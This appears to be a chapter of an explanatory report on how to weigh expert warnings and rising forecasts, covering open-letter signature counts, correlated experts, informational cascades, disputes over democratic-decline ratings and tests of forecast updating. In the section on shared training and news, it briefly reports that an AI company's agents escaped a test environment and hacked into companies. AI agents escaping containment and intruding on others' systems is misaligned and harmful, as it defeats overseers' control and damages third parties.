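The 20 *p*-values in the economists' appendix suggest that something about the latest round was different. The 12 comparisons that involve that round all have *p*-values of 0.14 or less, while the eight between earlier rounds all have *p*-values above 0.6. However, the 12 comparisons share the same new answers, so they are not 12 separate confirmations. The evidence for growing agreement also looks poor if we only count low *p*-values, because two are below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one on average, and none is below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). A paired test of one measure, chosen beforehand,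 would have been more convincing than any of the 20.

Even a poll with one question can involve multiple comparisons. Seven waves give 21 pairs to compare, and for each pair the organiser could compare means, medians or the share above any of several thresholds, for everyone or for stayers only. An organiser who tries all of these and publishes only the most striking result has run dozens of tests.

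The organiser can prevent this by publishing his rule before the wave opens. He might commit to testing only the average change in log-odds since the previous wave among stayers on the question about 2040. He should also state how large a change would matter in practice, because in a survey of 1,400 people even a trivial change can be statistically significant. He can still explore the other results if he labels them as ideas to test on the next wave.

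The pollster should publish the margin of error whether or not the change is significant. If each wave polls 50 experts and half of them return for the next, a measured rise of six points has a 95% interval from a fall of two points to a rise of 14. Reporting this as "no change" would be wrong, because opinion may well have risen by ten points.

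## What a growing number of warnings adds

The number of warnings can grow because of better publicity or because many people react to the same news, so a larger number is not always more evidence.

### Counts without a denominator

Open letters are the most visible counts of expert warnings. As Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, recall, more than 1,700 scientists signed a warning about environmental destruction in 1992, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. Their own second notice, 25 years later, had 15,364 signatories from 184 countries. The count had grown ninefold, but nobody can tell from it how far scientific opinion had moved, because

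signatures = number of scientists × share who see the letter × share of those who sign

If there were twice as many scientists as before, and three times the share of them saw the letter, a ninefold rise in signatures would need only a 1.5-fold rise in the share of those who signed after seeing it. Outreach therefore has a large effect on the count. Future of Life Institute's *15000 scientists sign second notice warning about climate change* (2017) ended with a link inviting any scientist reading it to sign, whereas in 1992 hardly anyone could have signed a letter through a web page.

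The share of people who sign a warning also depends on its text. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Somebody who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed could sign this letter, but not one that demanded a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. This increase is weak evidence that concern grew, because signatures accumulate while a letter stays open and people seldom withdraw their names.

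A reader can't interpret the 1,324 signatures without knowing how many people could have signed. They would be 26% of a combined staff of 5,000, but only 9% of a staff of 15,000. Even then, the people who didn't sign might have disagreed, been on holiday or never seen the letter.

A poll of a defined population avoids some of these problems. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks political science faculty at US universities to rate American democracy. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues report in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* that about 10,000 people are on the mailing list and that 500 to 1,000 usually complete a survey. This response rate is low, but the organisers know whom they invited, and each respondent has a permanent number. This let them check whether people who answer often are gloomier than people who answer once or twice, and they found no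 such pattern. A poll also shows the share of respondents who warn, which can fall even as the number of warnings rises, for example from 600 of 1,000 respondents (60%) in one wave to 700 of 1,400 (50%) in the next.

### How many independent experts a group is worth

Knowing the share who warn still doesn't settle how much evidence they have between them. Suppose each expert's answer has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation *r*. The average of *n* answers then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

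*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, sometimes surprisingly few.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 30 experts | 300 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 300 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 20 |
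| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation (*r*) of 0.2, 30 experts are worth 4.4 independent ones and 300 are worth 4.9. No number of experts can be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. The standard error of a poll describes how precisely it measures the opinion of the field. A poll of 300 is much more precise in this sense than a poll of 30, but it brings the reader hardly any closer to the truth about the event.

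*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, a 1991 follow-up to Clemen and Winkler's result, examines what one more expert contributes. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 31st expert of the same kind adds less than 0.02 of an independent expert. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to those of the first 30 adds one full independent expert, raising the group's equivalent from 4.4 to 5.4. Adding 270 more experts of the original kind would raise it by less. To get the full benefit, though, the organiser has to give the outsider 18% of the weight in the average, about seven times as much as each of the others.

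Experts' errors can have a correlation of 0.2 even if the experts share little evidence. Suppose each expert averages five equally reliable experimental results, four known only to him and one known to everybody. The common result makes up a fifth of every answer, so the errors have a correlation of 0.2. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers this kind of case, where opinions depend on each other through shared information, and studies how to pool them. Thirty such experts know 121 different results between them, as many as about 24 experts would if each knew five results of his own. But a simple average of their answers is only as accurate as the average of 4.4 independent experts, because it counts the common result 30 times. If the organiser asks what the experts relied on and learns what the common result was, he can count it once and get the accuracy of about 24.

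Shared training has a similar effect. If every specialist learned the same model of how a volcano or an economy works, a flaw in the model will mislead them all, however different their data. News can also reach everyone at once. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July, a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. The signatures of any signers persuaded by this incident all rest on the same piece of evidence. Other signers may have seen worrying results inside their own companies, which would be separate evidence, but the list of names doesn't show who they are.

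The formula is hard to apply because nobody can measure the correlation *r* directly while the outcome is unknown. If 30 experts all say 40%, they may all be right or all share the same error. An organiser can estimate *r* from the same experts' forecasts of events whose outcomes are already known, if those events resemble the one in question.

### How warnings spread from one expert to the next

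Experts can also become dependent by watching one another. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how people who reason sensibly can all copy a mistake. In a simple version of their model, a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and each expert runs a test that is right 70% of the time. The experts then announce in turn whether they think the danger is real. Everyone hears the announcements but sees only his own test result.

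Expert A tests positive and warns, and then Expert B does the same. If B had tested negative, the two results would have cancelled out, and we can assume that she would have followed her own test and not warned. Expert C tests negative, but he can infer from their warnings that A and B both tested positive. Their two results outweigh his, so he warns too. Expert D realises that C would have warned whatever his test showed, so she learns nothing from his warning. She is in the same position as C and also warns whatever her test shows, as does everyone after her.

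After 100 warnings, a listener has evidence from only two tests. The probability that the danger is real is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, the same as after the second warning. In about 16% of cases, the group settles on the wrong answer. If the 100 experts had published their test results, the majority of those results would almost never have pointed to the wrong answer.

Cascades of this kind depend on experts giving only a yes or a no. If they had announced probabilities, C would have said 70% after his negative test and 93% after a positive one, so D could have worked out his result and added it to her own. This is a good reason for a poll to collect probabilities and not just warnings. Because two test results are enough to start a cascade, a little public evidence on the other side can end it. A sudden fall in warnings may therefore reflect only a small piece of news.

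In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate six quantities, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. Between rounds, some participants saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual estimate. Among those who saw either kind of information, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. In a poll, this pattern would look like a field becoming surer of its forecast.

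Farrell replied in the same year that the typical individual's estimate had improved. Lorenz's team answered that individuals can improve even as the group's estimates narrow around a wrong average, because people who were far off gain by moving towards it. Later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the group's average did improve when everyone had the same number of contacts, because people who were already accurate changed their estimates less. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's view. Exchanging opinions is therefore not always harmful, but warnings that follow a famous scientist's announcement are weaker evidence than the same number given privately.

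These experiments used questions with known answers, and students who had little to lose by changing their minds. The health researchers on the Delphi panels that Khodyakov and colleagues studied also moved towards the middle of whichever group they were in, although a specialist with twenty years of work on a problem is presumably harder to sway than a student.

### Reasons to warn and reasons to keep quiet

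The number of public warnings can rise because speaking has become safer or more rewarding. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 specialists are privately worried. If their contracts restrict what they may say, perhaps five will sign a public warning. If management later welcomes the warning, perhaps 30 will. The count has risen sixfold, although the same 40 people are worried. An outsider learns that more people were worried than the five signatures suggested, but not that the danger has grown.

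Staff at AI companies have worked under both kinds of conditions. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier letter in which current and former employees complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a 2026 statement in which OpenAI itself said that it hoped to help develop ways of pacing AI progress. An OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" therefore probably took less of a risk than one who signed the earlier letter.

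Signing can also become easier once others have signed. In 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed another letter, urging limits on the military use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their statement that government pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Someone who already agreed with the letter but feared being alone could join once several hundred colleagues had signed. His signature would depend on theirs, even though he hadn't copied his opinion from them.

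Other incentives encourage warnings. People who warn get attention and sometimes research funding, and an expert who failed to foresee a disaster may get more blame than one who warned of a disaster that never came. After a famous failure to warn, experts may speak up at a lower level of concern than before.

A warning is informative to the extent that the expert would have kept quiet if there were no danger. For example, a reader might put the chance of a danger at 10%. Expert E would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, so her warning raises the odds by a factor of 1.5 and the probability to 14%. Expert F has strong reasons to keep quiet and would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real but only 5% if it weren't, so his warning raises the odds sixfold and the probability to 40%. E's silence would be more informative than F's, though, since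 it would lower the probability to below 3%.

An anonymous poll can show whether experts who speak publicly are typical of their field. In October 2022 Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared political scientists who tweeted about American democracy at least once a week (11% of those who answered the question) with the rest. The frequent tweeters rated the current state of American democracy at 66 out of 100, compared with 68 among other Twitter users and 65 among non-users. They were gloomier about the next five and ten years than the other Twitter users, but not significantly gloomier than the non-users. At least in this field, the most vocal experts were not much more alarmed than their colleagues.

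### When agreement justifies more confidence than the average

The opposite mistake is to give agreement too little weight. Suppose everyone accepts a base rate of 10% for an event, and three experts each have a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each expert's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%, so their average is also 31%. But somebody who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64:9, or 88%. If all three experts had relied on the same piece of evidence, 31% would be right.

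Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, gave this as one reason for adjusting an average forecast towards certainty. A forecaster who knows that he has seen only part of the evidence is rightly cautious, but the average of many cautious forecasts doesn't reflect the fact that together they have seen much more. The other reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards 50%. A common adjustment replaces the average *p* with

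*p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ]

where *a* is greater than 1. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a similar adjustment on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several widely used ways of averaging.

This formula can go badly wrong for early warnings of rare events, because it pushes every probability away from 50%. With *a* = 2, an average of 31% becomes 16%, although in the example the combined evidence supports 88%. When the experts have started from a low base rate and raised their estimates, the adjustment should move the average further away from the base rate. If the noise in the experts' evidence follows a normal distribution with equal correlations, the effective number of experts determines how far:

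combined log-odds = base-rate log-odds + *m* × (average log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

The result depends heavily on the correlation. If 30 experts all say 31% and the base rate is 10%, the formula gives 34% at a correlation of 0.9, 62% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.2. Thirty identical answers could therefore justify modest concern or near certainty, and readers can't tell which from the poll alone. An election forecaster can choose *a* by checking old forecasts against results. Nobody has such a record for an event that has never happened, so it is safer to publish the unadjusted average and ask the experts for their evidence. If they name different evidence, readers have a reason to take the danger more seriously than the average suggests.

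### Shared mood: the dispute over democratic decline

A shared mood is harder to detect than a shared experiment, because nobody cites it as a reason. Political scientists have argued about such a mood since Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned the evidence that democracy is declining worldwide. Much of this evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in Gothenburg whose experts score individual countries, and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. Average scores from both fell modestly in the decade to 2021.

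Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that need little judgement. Ruling parties had lost elections at a roughly constant rate since about 2000, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits in 234 cases and seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. An index of 12 such indicators stayed roughly level or rose slowly after 2000.

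Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these facts don't capture, or the experts may have become stricter after reading more about threats to democracy. In their model, the change in the average score is the real change plus the change in whatever influences all the experts at once. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are always harsher or more lenient than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

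Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, replying for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, argue that general pessimism among experts should lower scores nearly everywhere, whereas between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 did neither. The declines were mostly in freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society, and much less in the conduct of elections. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old scores, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% had revised any since 2019, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

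These tests are evidence against a strong mood that affects every score equally, but weaker evidence against one that affects only countries in the news or only vaguer questions. The test of old scores is also weak, since an expert who has become stricter may not bother to revise what he entered years ago. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, their model probably could not correct for it.

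They also have serious objections to Little and Meng's index. It gives a lack of term limits the same weight as a lack of the right to vote, and many of its indicators are so easy to meet that a democracy could decline a long way before losing points. For 43% of country-years, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the gap to Little and Meng having measured a narrower range of things.

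Little and Meng respond in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that nobody has disputed their main finding, that electoral competition had not declined. They ask why, if leaders have been weakening people's rights, those leaders aren't staying in power longer. They also point out that none of the replies tests for standards that shift over time. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had found that experts V-Dem invited to take part were more positive than others about 12 of 13 countries, so the project doesn't seem to select pessimists. But they acknowledge that they could not detect a bias that had spread through the whole discipline.

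In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested whether thinking about global democracy first changes how experts rate their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible, and 88% thought that democracy had declined globally over the past decade. A random half were asked about the world before their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), these experts rated their country's trend at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. As a comparison, the experts also rated the trend in restaurant quality in their country. Being asked about global democracy first lowered that rating from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference.

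The experiment by Marquardt and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that experts can keep the global mood out of judgements about their own subject. The 95% interval for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it includes the effect found for restaurants. Changing the order of two questions also can't remove the effect of ten years of reading the same news, so both halves of the sample may have shared the same mood from the start.

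They also estimated how the experts' actual V-Dem scores would differ if the experts were as optimistic about global democracy as they are pessimistic. The typical change in a score since 2012 would have been a rise of 0.04 instead of a fall of 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. They regard this difference as small, but a bias of that size would be enough to explain the average decline these experts recorded. However, pessimism and lower scores are only correlated, and the causation may run the other way, because experts who watch their own country decline may become gloomier about the world.

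More recent ratings of the United States don't show experts growing steadily more pessimistic. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, experts rated American democracy between 60 and 70 out of 100 in 23 surveys from 2017 on, while the press wrote a great deal about threats to democracy. The rating then dropped to 53 by April 2025, in the first months of Donald Trump's second presidency, and was 54 that September. If the news had been making experts stricter every year, their ratings should have fallen much earlier. The 2025 drop may still reflect a shared overreaction by political scientists to particular events.

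Neither side has settled whether the global decline up to 2021 was real. The average scores fell so little that a slight shift in the experts' standards could explain it. The case for large declines in particular countries is much stronger, because a general mood among experts can't easily explain why they lowered some countries' scores sharply and left most others unchanged.

### Deciding whether a new warning adds evidence

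A reader who hears of a new warning can work through these questions:

- **Who else could have warned?** If nobody knows how many people saw the letter or received the survey, a rising count is a reason to run a poll and not a substitute for one.
- **Had the expert heard the others first?** A private answer counts for more than a signature under a list of famous names.
- **What evidence does the expert cite?** Group the warnings by their evidence and look for results that appear only once.
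- **Does the expert use a different method or come from a different field?** One such person may add more than a hundred close colleagues.
- **What would it have cost to say nothing, or to say the opposite?** Check whether that cost has changed since the last wave.
- **Is this a changed mind or a new voice?** A joiner who has held the same view for ten years may show that the old panel was unrepresentative, but not that the danger has grown.
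- **What else should have changed if the warning is right?** Look for a measurement that doesn't depend on the same experts' judgement.

Suppose 12 more experts warn this year than last. Eight of them cite the same published experiment, three cite unpublished results from three different laboratories, and one gives no reason. The new evidence amounts to about four results, not 12. The eight still add something if each checked the experiment independently, since any of them might have found a flaw. They add almost nothing if they only read about it in the news.

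## What a rising forecast implies about the outcome

Suppose a rise is real. The same experts have answered the same question about a fixed date, and their average has gone from 20% to 30% in a year. A reader could take 30% as the chance of the event and ignore the earlier figure, or reason that the average is still climbing, so the true chance must be higher than 30%. Economists have studied this choice for decades with forecasts of growth and inflation, because they can soon compare those forecasts with the outcomes.

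### Why a well-formed forecast has no expected direction

An expert who expects to say 30% next year should say 30% now. If she believes the coming evidence will, on balance, support a higher figure, she already has a reason to give it. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, so her expected revision is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

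Her forecast will still move. Say that a laboratory will report an important experiment this year, and she gives it a 25% chance of success. If it succeeds, she will put the chance of the event at 50%, and if it fails, at 10%. Today she should say

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

Her forecast is three times as likely to fall as to rise, but a rise would be three times as large.

In this example, a rise in the forecast is a sign that the event is coming. The experiment succeeds in 62.5% of the cases in which the event later happens and in 15.6% of the cases in which it doesn't. Success is four times as common before the event, so it raises the expert's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. A reader who goes above 50% because the forecast has been rising counts the experiment twice. By the same logic, if one forecast has risen from 10% to 35% and another has fallen from 60% to 35%, both events have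 a 35% chance.

The argument applies only to forecasts of the same event, since rolling horizons make answers drift without any news. Even with a fixed date, readers see only part of the picture, because a poll stops when the event happens. The expert in the earlier example who gives the event a 5% chance every year goes from 40.1% to 22.6% after five quiet years, but there was also a 22.6% chance that the event would happen in those years and take her to 100%:

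0.226 × 100% + 0.774 × 22.6% = 40.1%

So if the forecast rises while a poll is still running, the experts have received enough worrying news to outweigh the quiet years, and their latest figure should already account for both.

### Testing whether experts meet the benchmark

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this argument into a test. If each revision reflects only fresh news, nobody can predict it from earlier revisions. The researcher therefore estimates

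revision now = *a* + λ × previous revision + error

and checks whether λ is zero. A positive λ means that rises tend to follow rises. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. He concluded, in a phrase that Naked Capitalism (2014) reproduces, that forecasters break "bad news to ourselves slowly".

In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters adjusted to shocks slowly, as if they disliked making large, rapid changes. A forecaster may have good professional reasons to revise slowly, since doubling a figure within a month can make him look as though he was careless before.

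Later work found substantially less of this slowness in individual forecasts than in averages. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, ran Nordhaus's regression on forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, using revisions over three months. For the average forecasts at the shortest horizons, λ was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. Most individual forecasters updated often.

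Nordhaus's test can be run before the outcome is known, so an organiser could use it on a poll about an event decades away. But seven annual waves yield six revisions and only five pairs of neighbouring ones. Noise also lowers the correlation between neighbouring revisions. If one wave is too high by chance, the revision into it is too large and the next one is too small. When opinion never changes and each wave draws a fresh sample, the correlation is −0.5. In a small poll, the test can therefore fail to detect experts who update too slowly.

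Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test something different, whether people become more certain as they change their minds. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no event. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, then

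(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, *p* is already known and the expected value of *q* is *p*, so both sides are zero on average.

Now take an expert who answers 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% in four waves.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 | 0.0800 |
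| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.0900 |
| 35% to 50% | 0.0225 | −0.0225 | 0.0450 |
| Total | 0.0550 | −0.1600 | 0.2150 |

The expert has moved a good deal and become less certain at every step, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.215. A rational expert could easily produce this result, even though it looks like a failure to meet the benchmark. Suppose the technology has to clear three obstacles before it has an even chance of working, and failure at any of them would end the project. If the chances of clearing them are 50%, 57% and 70%, a rational expert will start at 10% and raise her forecast to 20%, 35% and 50% as the project clears each one. The project clears all three in one case out of five. In the other four her forecast falls to zero, and over all five cases the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty averages zero.

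A rational expert's forecasts can't go from 10% to 50% more than a fifth of the time. If more than a fifth of her 10% forecasts reached 50%, and half of those events then happened, more than 10% of all the events would happen. One such rise is therefore mildly surprising but doesn't prove that she is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin also calculate that one complete series of forecasts starting at 10% must have a total movement above 1.64 to reject rationality at the 5% level. The expert's total so far is 0.055, and it will be only 0.305 if the answer arrives next year and takes her to 0 or 100%. A small total in a single series doesn't refute rationality either, because a rational forecaster can climb in tiny steps for years.

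Chance is a less likely explanation when forecasts of many unrelated events rise. If 20 forecasts of separate events start at 10%, on average at most four should reach 50%, and the chance that ten or more do is about 0.3%. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 55 series like the expert's. Twenty experts who all climb from 10% to 50% on the same question don't count as 20 series, since they have all seen much of the same news.

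When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. This could happen if forecasters overreacted to news or forgot how rare an event was to begin with. The excess also means that forecasts tended to drift back towards 50%, so low forecasts were more likely to be too low than too high. But the test compares a forecast with 50% without accounting for the direction of its last move, so this result is little evidence of whether a rise will continue.

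### Why an average can move too slowly

Nordhaus's result seems to accuse forecasters of irrationality. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, offered a more charitable explanation, in which every forecaster behaves sensibly and the average still lags. They asked whether a change in the consensus forecast predicts how wrong it will turn out to be:

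outcome − average forecast = β₀ + β₁ × latest revision of the average + error

β₁ is zero if the consensus absorbs news fully. A positive β₁ means that outcomes tend to lie further in the direction the forecast has just moved, so the forecast hasn't moved far enough. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports an estimate of 1.2 for US inflation over the coming year. If the consensus rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, this estimate implies that inflation will be about 2.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 3.1%, so the consensus has risen by less than half as much as it should have.

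The explanation depends on experts having separate, imperfect information. Suppose everyone starts out expecting inflation of 2%, and it is going to be 4%. Each forecaster sees a private signal equal to 4% plus or minus a random error. He knows the signal is about as unreliable as his starting point, so he averages the two. A forecaster who sees 5% forecasts 3.5%, and one who sees 3% forecasts 2.5%. Neither could do better, because neither can tell whether his signal was too high or too low.

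The random errors cancel in the average, however. The average signal is 4%, but the average forecast is 3% because each forecaster held back to allow for error in his own signal. If they receive fresh signals in the next two quarters, the average forecast rises to 3.3% and then 3.5%. An outsider who saw the first rise could have predicted the next two, although no forecaster could have predicted his own revision. For the same reason, when several experts hold different evidence about a yes-or-no event, their combined evidence justifies going further than their average forecast.

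β₁ measures how cautious the average forecast is. If the average covers a share *G* of the distance to the outcome, the remaining distance is (1 − *G*)/*G* times the distance it has just covered, and that ratio is β₁. A *G* of one half gives a β₁ of 1, and an estimate of 1.2 corresponds to a *G* of about 45%.

The average forecast could also move slowly because some forecasters don't bother to update, even if everyone who does update goes straight to the right answer. Dovern and colleagues think this is less likely for growth forecasts, since most individuals revise them frequently. It is more plausible for a yearly poll about a distant event, because an expert who spends ten minutes on the questionnaire may repeat his previous answer.

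Private signals don't easily explain why the average lags even after organisers publish it. A forecaster who saw it rise from 2% to 3% could infer that his colleagues' signals pointed to something closer to 4%. The panellists in Dovern and colleagues' data had probably seen each other's forecasts from the month before, but their average still lagged. Either they pay too little attention to published forecasts, or they don't know enough about how cautious their colleagues are to make this inference.

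### When individuals overreact

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters as well as on the average. Individuals who raised their forecasts had usually raised them too far. The private-signal account can't fully explain this, because it implies that individuals' errors are unpredictable from their own revisions. Across 22 series of forecasts of the US economy and interest rates, the coefficient for the average was positive in 17, and the coefficient for individuals was negative in 14.

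| Forecast | β₁ for the average | β₁ for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

Positive figures mean that forecasts react too little, and negative figures mean that they react too much. The pattern does not hold for unemployment, where both individual and average forecasts react too little, or for federal spending, where both react too much. The 0.18 for individual inflation forecasts could easily be zero.

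Careless answers can also produce a negative coefficient. If someone writes 5% when he means 3%, his revision is too high and his error is too low, even though he hasn't overreacted. Bordalo and colleagues allowed for this by comparing revisions at one horizon with errors at another, and individuals still seemed to overreact.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average underreacts, because each overreacts to his own information and doesn't react at all to what the others know. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the example with inflation of 4%, each forecaster would then give his private signal a weight of three quarters instead of half. The average rises from 2% to 3.5%, which is still short of 4%, so β₁ for the average is 0.5/1.5, or about +0.33. For individuals it is about −0.33, because each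 of them trusts his own signal too much.

Now suppose that all the forecasters see the same noisy signal of 4%, perhaps from one widely reported set of figures. Averaging no longer removes the error in the signal, so the best forecast is 3% for both the group and each member. If they overreact by half, they all say 3.5%. The average is then too high and will probably fall next.

After a rise, the average forecast will probably rise further if each expert has learned something different, but it may already be too high if they have all reacted to one announcement. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer later argued that overreaction sometimes also affects the consensus, making forecasts too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad times.

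### Extrapolating a trend for a new event

Applying a coefficient from this research to a poll about a disaster would imply quite different chances depending on which model the coefficient came from. With a λ of 0.4, a rise from 20% to 30% would be followed by further rises of 4 points, then 1.6, and so on, or 6.7 more in total.

| Assumption | Implied chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Experts have absorbed the news fully | 30% |
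| The average has momentum, with λ = 0.4 | 37% |
| The average reacts too little, with β₁ = 1.2 | 42% |
| Everyone overreacted by half to the same news | 27% |

Even these figures are less precise than they look. If the average had risen from 50% to 80%, a β₁ of 1.2 would imply a 116% chance.

Even for inflation, the coefficient changes over time. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, the economist Tabor reports that he and Roman Frydman estimated it separately for different periods. For the average forecast, the estimate was 1.1 in the 1970s, when inflation surged, and 0.07 from 1980 to 2019, which is indistinguishable from zero. Extrapolating a rise in the consensus would therefore have worked well in the 1970s but helped hardly at all from 1980 to 2019.

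Joshua Stillwagon, whose 2026 paper Tabor summarises in his *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), used the data to determine where the periods begin and end. He found that the average reacted too little only after 1999, which is hard to reconcile with Tabor's dates, and that individuals overreacted in every period. Individual overreaction therefore seems the more durable result. The average reacts too little only in some periods, and a reader can't know in advance whether he is living in one of them.

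Inflation forecasts also differ from forecasts of an unprecedented event in ways that affect whether to correct a rise upwards or downwards. Inflation forecasters get a result every quarter and can learn from their errors. Researchers can estimate β₁ only because they have many such results, whereas a poll about one event will have a single outcome, which comes too late for the estimate to be useful. Most of the evidence also concerns forecasts for about a year ahead. According to *Long-Run Inflation Expectations* (2025), professional forecasters' expectations for the distant future overreact to news, partly because they are too confident in their private information. If a poll about the 2040s resembles those long-run forecasts more than the year-ahead ones, the cautious correction to a sharp rise is downwards.

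The time between waves also matters, because the gap shrinks each quarter. With a β₁ of 1.2, about 55% of it remains after one quarter, but only 0.55⁴, or 9%, after a year. If specialists in a technology absorbed news as quickly as inflation forecasters do, a rise in an annual poll would predict almost no further rise. They might be slower, though, because they aren't paid to update a forecast for 2045.

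The sensible default is therefore to use the latest forecast without adding anything for the trend. Three waves of rising forecasts aren't a good enough reason to depart from it. A reader who does so should be able to name something the experts haven't yet taken into account, such as one another's unpublished results.

### Reading a rise as an alarm

Readers who don't trust the level of a forecast at all can still learn from a rise. If experts in a field tend to be pessimistic, a 30% forecast might correspond to a true probability of 10%, but their usual pessimism largely cancels out when one wave is compared with the next. These readers can treat a rise as a yes-or-no signal and compare how often it has occurred before real events with how often it has occurred when no event followed.

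Suppose that 5% of dangers of some kind turn into real events, that expert warnings rise before 80% of those events, and that they also rise in 20% of the cases in which nothing happens. Among 1,000 such dangers, 50 become real, and 40 of these have a rise first. Of the 950 that come to nothing, 190 have a rise too. A reader who sees a rise is looking at one of 230 cases, of which 40 are real:

40 / (40 + 190) = 17%

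The rise has more than tripled the probability of the event, but five out of six such rises are false alarms. Many people would guess that the probability is about 80%, because they confuse the share of events that were preceded by a rise with the share of rises that were followed by an event.

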